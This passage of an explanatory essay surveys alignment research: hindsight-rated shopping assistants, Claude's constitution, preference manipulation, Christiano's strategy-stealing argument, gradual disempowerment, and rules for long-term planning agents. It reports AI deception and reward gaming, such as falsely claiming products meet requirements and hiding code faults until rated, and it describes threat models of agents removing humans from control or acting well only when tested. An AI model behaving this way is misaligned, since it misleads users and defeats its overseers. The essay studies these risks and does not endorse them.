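If people judge advice better after seeing its consequences, developers could wait before asking for a rating. But this is slow, and some advice is too dangerous to try out on people. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead use a language model to simulate the consequences, and show them to the evaluator before asking for a rating.

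Suppose the director asks whether the library's free room has a level entrance. The room is worth 1 to her if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and finding another room is worth 0. The assistant thinks there is only a 10% chance of a level entrance. If it tells her there is one, she becomes 95% sure, so she expects the room to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and gives the reply that rating. If it honestly says it doubts there is one, she looks elsewhere and rates the reply 0. If the rating instead comes after a simulated meeting, the false assurance averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the honest reply gets the higher rating.

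The method works because the assistant's claim changes the director's beliefs but not the simulation. The simulation may be wrong about the entrance, but the assistant can't make it wrong by lying to her. The assistant could still earn a high rating by recommending something the simulation consistently overrates.

Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants in this way, using language models to play the customers and judges. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. The hindsight version said that none of the products had it. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Each person rated the assistant after making a decision, and buyers rated it again after learning whether the product met their requirements.

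| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a choice was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest product that met the requirement divided by the price paid. People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants at first. With the assistant trained on immediate ratings, this initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with the value of their choices.

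The conditions were favourable because the requirement was clear and the result arrived within minutes. A simulation can check a product's resolution much more easily than it can predict how the caretaker will feel about the charity next year, and Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of consequences will need something more elaborate. Hindsight also makes approval depend on outcomes again, which is how cheating returned in DeepMind's loan experiment. Here, the assistant could earn reward by steering the simulated customer towards choices that will look good afterwards.

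### Writing the distinction down

Developers can also describe the difference between wants and interests in words. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company intends its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to consider what a user wants from the current exchange, the "final goals" behind the request, her unstated standards, her right to make her own decisions, and her long-term wellbeing. A final goal here is a purpose such as having a program that works. This is usually still an instrumental preference, closer to what the user would want on reflection than to a terminal goal.

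In the angry email example, the director's immediate want is an opinion on her draft, and her underlying goal is to get a room on Tuesday. Both are reasons to mention the wrong date. If she still wants to send a complaint, Claude should state its concerns and then help, because the decision is hers. Askell and Carlsmith accept users relying on Claude in ways the users would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Suggesting a phone call would therefore be more appropriate if the director had said she wanted to get better at awkward conversations.

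Instructions like these cover cases that nobody has rated, and they include warnings against both flattery and paternalism. They don't specify how much short-term annoyance a given long-term benefit is worth, so Claude has to judge that each time. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

A model can even give good-sounding reasons for harmful behaviour. When Williams and colleagues asked one of their therapy assistants to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. An assessor should therefore look at what the assistant does. One test is to give the assistant the same angry email from two users, one who seems independent and one who seems to need its approval, and check whether it tells both of them about the date.

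### When the agent can change what people want

All these remedies treat the director's preferences as something for the assistant to find out. But a year of conversation with an assistant could also change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this by making the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An agent that tries to satisfy people at every moment then maximises

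R_{θ₀} + R_{θ₁} + R_{θ₂} + …

where R_{θ_t} is the reward as the person judges it at step t. The agent can raise the total by doing what the person wants or by changing θ.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one earns a reward of −100. But seeing it makes him enjoy them, so each one after that earns 100. If leaving him alone earns 0, an agent that looks one step ahead won't show him any. Showing them would break even over two steps, gain 100 over three, and gain 800 over ten. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't change back. If the changed person can give higher rewards on average than the original one ever would, an agent with a long enough horizon will have an incentive to make the change.

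A short horizon removes that incentive but encourages other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets attention immediately but loses trust later, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will use it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations. Flattery can work the same way. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. An assistant trained on the director's satisfaction over a year would have less reason to flatter her if she eventually saw through it, but more reason to make her easier to satisfy, perhaps by gradually persuading her that nobody minds a few steps at the entrance.

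Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and found a drawback in each:

| Preferences that count | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The agent gains by making them easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person had at the start | The agent may stop the person from changing their mind |
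| Those the person would have had without the agent | The agent can't help the person to improve on them |
| Those at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | Doing nothing may be the only option |
| Those at the present step only | Clickbait still pays, and the agent can't plan |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have | An agent must do at least as well as inaction on all of them, which may leave only inaction |

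An agent can change someone even when it serves a fixed set of that person's preferences. Derek, for example, wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An agent that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet, and will keep encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

Preferences on reflection belong in the row for preferences that designers consider correct. The designers must decide how the director should reflect, and whether to use the reflection of the director who first installed the assistant or the one who has spent a year talking to it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula will settle such questions, but they point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

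MONA partly solves this problem. Because the foresight comes from the director's present judgement and not from later rewards, the assistant has no incentive to spend the year changing her. It can still gain by winning her over within the reply she is about to rate, so some ratings should come from people who know her aims but haven't been talking to the assistant.

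## Whether short-term help protects long-term values

Suppose the director's assistant works as its designers hoped. It understands what she wants done next, including what she would want after an hour's thought, and it neither flatters her nor tries to change her. She gets her rooms and budgets, but the assistant doesn't aim at any particular future for the town, so after thirty years of weeks that went well, the town could still be in a state she would never have chosen.

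### Christiano's three defences

Christiano's essay on ambitious and narrow value learning, which Arbital preserves, gives three reasons why short-term help might go further than it first appears.

Some instrumental goals are useful for almost any values a person might hold, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and influence, and better understanding the world and their own wishes. An assistant can use all its ability to pursue these goals. The director of a food charity may not know whether she would serve fewer meals this winter to fund a campaign that might end hunger in twenty years, but a reserve fund would help her either way. The assistant does need to understand what control means, since money in accounts that only the assistant understands wouldn't really be under her control. It doesn't need to settle questions on which her own intuitions conflict, and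 it can keep asking her as circumstances change.

An assistant can also help people think. It can point out a wrong figure in the director's reasoning, or an argument she would reject if she looked at it again. Such mistakes get in the way of her immediate aim, which is to think clearly, so the assistant can recognise them without knowing what she should conclude. Christiano also suggested giving people more time, many advisers and automated tools. Developers might then define a good outcome as one that a person would judge good after deliberating with this help.

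Finally, people with capable assistants can make much better plans of their own. The director could ask for a forecast of rents, then for the three worst flaws in her plan, then for a cheaper version. Each request is short-term, and she still chooses the long-term aim. Christiano thought this might be all the help people need, though he granted that researchers didn't understand very well how the narrow and ambitious projects were related.

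### If every strategy is open to everyone

All three defences assume that people will keep enough influence to act on whatever they decide. But people may have to compete for that influence with AI systems that pursue fixed long-term goals without consulting anyone. Christiano considered this problem in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to shape the distant future, people with similar resources could use a similar one to gain as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can later use for any purpose.

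The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too. People's AI systems only need to be as good as a rival at finding strategies, so nobody has to spy on the rival.

Suppose people run 99 of a hundred equally rich groups, and an AI with goals nobody shares runs the last. If the AI finds a way to make its resources grow by 30% a year, the other groups' systems can find it too. After t years, people have 99 × 1.3^t and the AI has 1.3^t, so people still hold 99% of the total. If the groups are instead fighting over a fixed total, each can expect a hundredth of it by symmetry, so people can again expect 99%.

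The answer changes if people invest less than the AI does. Christiano imagined them devoting only a tenth of their resources to influencing the future. In the model, their 9.9 units then grow alongside the AI's 1, and the AI ends up with about 9% instead of 1%. He considered this a one-time loss, because whatever people do invest grows as fast as the AI's resources. A majority might recover some of it by taxing savers.

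A handicap that recurs every year is much more serious. If waiting for people's decisions cuts their groups' growth from 30% to 20%, the AI catches up with all 99 groups together after

log 99 / log(1.3/1.2) ≈ 57 years

If the cut is only from 30% to 29%, it takes about 600 years. Even this smaller handicap could matter, because Christiano intended the argument to cover an interim period of perhaps 1,000 years, after which he expected people to have better methods.

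His essay and the discussion below it identify several conditions that the argument needs:

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| AI that serves people is as capable as AI that doesn't | Making it safe costs speed or ability |
| People invest as much in future influence | They spend most of their resources on the present |
| People can survive the contest | They need food and air, while a rival may be reckless or want a barren world |
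| People will use the same methods | A rival gains from cruelty that they refuse to copy |
| People keep hold of their resources | They give them to an AI with other goals because it seems a good idea at the time |
| Influence stays flexible | People use up something they later discover they needed |

Christiano thought the assumption was mostly true. A later reviewer praised his essay but took its list of exceptions as evidence that the assumption was mostly false, because an AI with unwanted goals would have many tactical advantages.

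### The limit of the user's foresight

In his essay on act-based agents, preserved on Arbital, Christiano concedes that all such agents have only as much foresight as their users. This limit is built into the design and may be a handicap, but he thought it was partly why the agents tolerate errors so well. If people can't understand how an action would help them, the agent doesn't take it.

Suppose the assistant predicts that the town's largest warehouse will close in three years, doubling demand for the charity's food. The charity will then need more space, and a suitable empty shop is cheap now. If the director can follow the evidence, she will buy the shop. But if the forecast rests on thousands of small patterns in freight prices that nobody can explain to her, she must either trust it blindly or let the shop go. An ambitious value learner would buy the shop without needing her to understand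 the forecast.

Users therefore have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. Christiano thought this was more realistic than it sounds, because users can have other assistants help them judge, or delegate to people they trust, as they already do with the engineers at Google. He also thought it would be fine for users to take a few days over a decision that an AI makes in a few seconds. But someone who takes three days over a decision that takes an AI five seconds can review only about one in 52,000. She would have to set general policies, check a few cases, and leave the rest to assistants that judge as she would.

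Christiano meant direct human involvement to work only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was when he wrote, and he saw little point in planning further ahead.

### Competing with agents that don't wait

Wei Dai argued that an agent that respects its user's mistakes will lose to one that applies superhuman planning directly to a goal. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may see that the program is getting into better positions, but she can respond only by handing every move to her own program that plays to win. A program that served her wishes about individual pieces would not help her.

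Christiano replied that he had in mind general short-term preferences, like wanting to make money and stay in control of whatever company made it, rather than a preference as specific as starting a car company. Even an assistant that knew nothing else about its user could look for strategies that serve many different long-term goals. If the user thought her rivals were gathering more useful resources than she was, the assistant could gather those resources too.

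This looked to Dai like a change of definition, because Christiano seemed to rely on very narrow preferences when arguing that agents would be safe, and on much broader ones when arguing that they could compete. The director can easily check whether she has a room for Tuesday, but she would find it far harder to check whether an assistant is acquiring the right kind of influence for the next thirty years.

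Christiano answered that imitators, approval-directed agents and narrow value learners were candidates for one step in iterated amplification. He didn't expect any of them to exceed its overseer. The system people eventually used would learn from an overseer much more capable than any individual. This clarifies the definition, but it means act-based agents can compete only if amplification preserves their ability and safety through every round.

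There may also be less to gain from distant planning than Dai assumes. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect AI to have its main advantage in short, well-defined decisions, because the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. People with short-horizon assistants could then compete with an AI that plans decades ahead. One reply was that resources and technology keep growing over long periods, which leaves much room for better planning. In the model with a hundred groups, the AI can overtake people just by reinvesting a little more effectively every year, without foreseeing any particular event.

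### Mistakes that nobody wants to correct

People could win this competition and still use their influence badly. Christiano told Dai he was worried that people might neglect or misunderstand the long-term future, and that AI would give them new ways to ruin it. Dai's objection about mistakes applies here too, because an agent that defers to people's wishes may defer to their philosophical errors, or to values that someone has corrupted.

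Suppose the director spends several years reading material from a campaign that claims free food makes people idle. The assistant always serves her current views, so it helps her tighten the rules on who can use the food bank. Eventually she turns away half the families she once wanted to help and is satisfied with the result. She may have learned something, or the campaign may have manipulated her, but her satisfaction is not evidence for either.

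Christiano fears that something like this could happen to a whole society. In an interview with Filan (2021), he said that a society gets few chances to work out what it values. If it takes a bad path, there is nobody outside it to notice the mistake, and its members are "by construction now happy with where you are". If a world with AI and a world without it came to different views of what is good, he wouldn't know which to trust, and both would scare him. His hope that assistants will help people deliberate therefore depends on how well they help as well as whether people welcome it.

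People's wishes conflict, so an assistant might read its user correctly and still let her be corrupted, even if she would object to that if she thought about it. The director wants to do good, but she also wants nobody to question her beliefs. One commenter on this debate pointed out that an assistant might satisfy such wishes as well as anything could, and its user might still end up miserable. Developers could tell the assistant to give priority to wishes the director would endorse on reflection. She might then become wiser, but only because the developers had decided which of her wishes counted most. The commenter thought this approach came close to ambitious value learning and left people with less chance to correct a mistake in the original design.

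Even an assistant that only gives advice can gradually take control of decisions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that this happens as fast as the user stops second-guessing the assistant, which in turn depends on the advice it has already given. If every sound draft reduced the share of drafts that the director checks by 1%, she would be checking only 5% of them after 300 drafts. Developers may establish before launch that no single answer can do much harm, but this can stop being true as she grows more trusting. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that assistants could periodically ask people to reflect on how they use them. If the director doesn't skip the question, it might help her notice that she has stopped checking.

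### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a whole society can lose influence without any AI trying to seize it. Employers listen to workers, and governments to citizens, partly because they need them. If machines become more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship, employers and governments will lose that reason to listen. Most AI systems also act for companies and governments, whose interests may differ from those of ordinary people more than they seem to.

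Suppose every organisation in the director's county has an assistant that does exactly what its managers want. The supermarkets replace their cashiers, and the council comes to depend on taxes on data centres rather than on wages. Each decision suits the people who make it, but more families need the food bank, and the council has less reason to listen to them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, disputes how far this would go. It points out that if people stop earning wages, the income from automated work still goes to whoever owns the machines. Governments could tax that income, and truthful AI advisers could warn the owners if they were about to lose control. The notes therefore expect power to concentrate in a few people's hands. They estimate that everyone losing power after developers have solved the technical problem of alignment is about a tenth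 as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They also argue that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

This is a good reason to doubt that the owners would lose everything, but it is little comfort to people who own nothing, such as many of the food bank's users. Even for owners, owning things may not be enough protection. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, compares the owners to kings who began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

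Critics have asked for a concrete story in which even the owners lose control, and the same notes sketch one. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers, who prefer assistants that play down the long-term drawbacks of what the customers are doing. People who insist on the truth are less keen to deploy AI, so their share of wealth shrinks. These assistants aren't fully honest, so the story doesn't quite show that people would lose control if every assistant worked as designed. But it suggests how the market could reward the same flattery that immediate ratings reward.

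Another argument in the notes is that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, with AI to help them. Christiano told Filan that delegation might be hard to reverse because there may be no other way to get things done as efficiently, and because people may not be able to tell whether things are going well. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. If people could slow that progress when the first harms appeared, they would have a better chance of recovering.

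### The pull towards longer tasks

Companies have a strong reason to let agents work longer on their own, because frequent supervision is expensive. If a thousand agents each need ten minutes of someone's attention every hour, a company needs about 167 people to supervise them. If each agent needs ten minutes only once in an eight-hour day, 21 people are enough.

Developers can train an agent for a long task without a long training horizon by using people's approval of each stage, but they may be tempted to lengthen the horizon anyway. Another reply to Barak and Edelman describes how this could happen. A developer first rewards an assistant for code that looks good after a day, and the assistant learns to hide faults for a day. The developer then waits a month before giving the reward, which prevents that trick but teaches the assistant to plan a month ahead. A series of such corrections,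 each reasonable by itself, removes the short horizon that was supposed to keep the assistant safe.

A strictly short horizon also makes an agent less useful. In a 2024 interview with Jakub Kraus, Michael Cohen described an agent that talks to one person in a sealed room. When the person presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, so the agent can't gain reward from what happens outside. Cohen thought people could build such an agent, but accepted that it couldn't interact quickly with the wider economy. Kraus expected that, without outside intervention, businesses would build AI that had no such limit.

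### Restricting long-term planners

Governments could counter this commercial pressure by limiting which agents companies may build. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose rules for long-term planning agents. They define these as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when they expect it to better advance a given goal over a long time horizon. Reinforcement learners with long horizons are the main example, but an ambitious value learner would also fit the definition.

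The concern is that if people can withhold reward from a capable agent of this kind, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process. Testing can't settle whether it would do so. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's own research centre, asks how anyone could find out whether an agent would escape human control without giving it the chance. An agent that recognises a test could also behave well until its release. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. CFG, a European think tank, urged countries at the 2024 AI summit in South Korea to prohibit such agents until someone proves them safe.

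An effective ban would partly answer Dai's objection about competition, because people who wait to be consulted would no longer compete with agents that plan for decades without consulting anyone. The ban would have to work in every country able to build such agents, and for this Cohen suggested treaties or limits on access to hardware. It would do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because short-horizon assistants could also cause it.

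Cohen told Kraus that some long-term planning agents could be "not only benign but magnificent", and that the rules would inevitably stop some harmless systems. Cohen would relax the rules once researchers could tell harmless systems from dangerous ones, and would exempt systems that basically only imitate people. But current chatbots combine imitation with reward training, which Cohen called an "unholy hybrid", so regulators would have to decide how much reward training makes a model a planner, and how far ahead counts as long-term. Anyone who shares Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking will also want better evidence before banning a whole class of systems.

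The most detailed criticism concerns how to measure capability. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developers trained it with enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities, which in practice suggests a limit on training computation. Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, argues that this misses agents that get much of their planning ability from searching and reasoning after training. The language model Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, above the threshold of 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. A smaller model that searches through many possible plans might stay below the threshold and still plan better. Counting the computation an agent uses while it works isn't a reliable alternative, because agents can store results, share them with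 one another and keep learning.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent can take without a person's involvement. If experience shows that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow sequences of T. They would only need to count the agent's actions, not judge the state of the world, which nobody can fully observe.

The additional action might still complete a harmful plan that the earlier actions had prepared. An agent that reached its limit could also pass the work to another agent. How well the limit worked would depend largely on what counts as a person's involvement. If the director had to click "continue" after every hundred actions but no longer read what she was approving, her assistant could carry on indefinitely without exceeding the limit.
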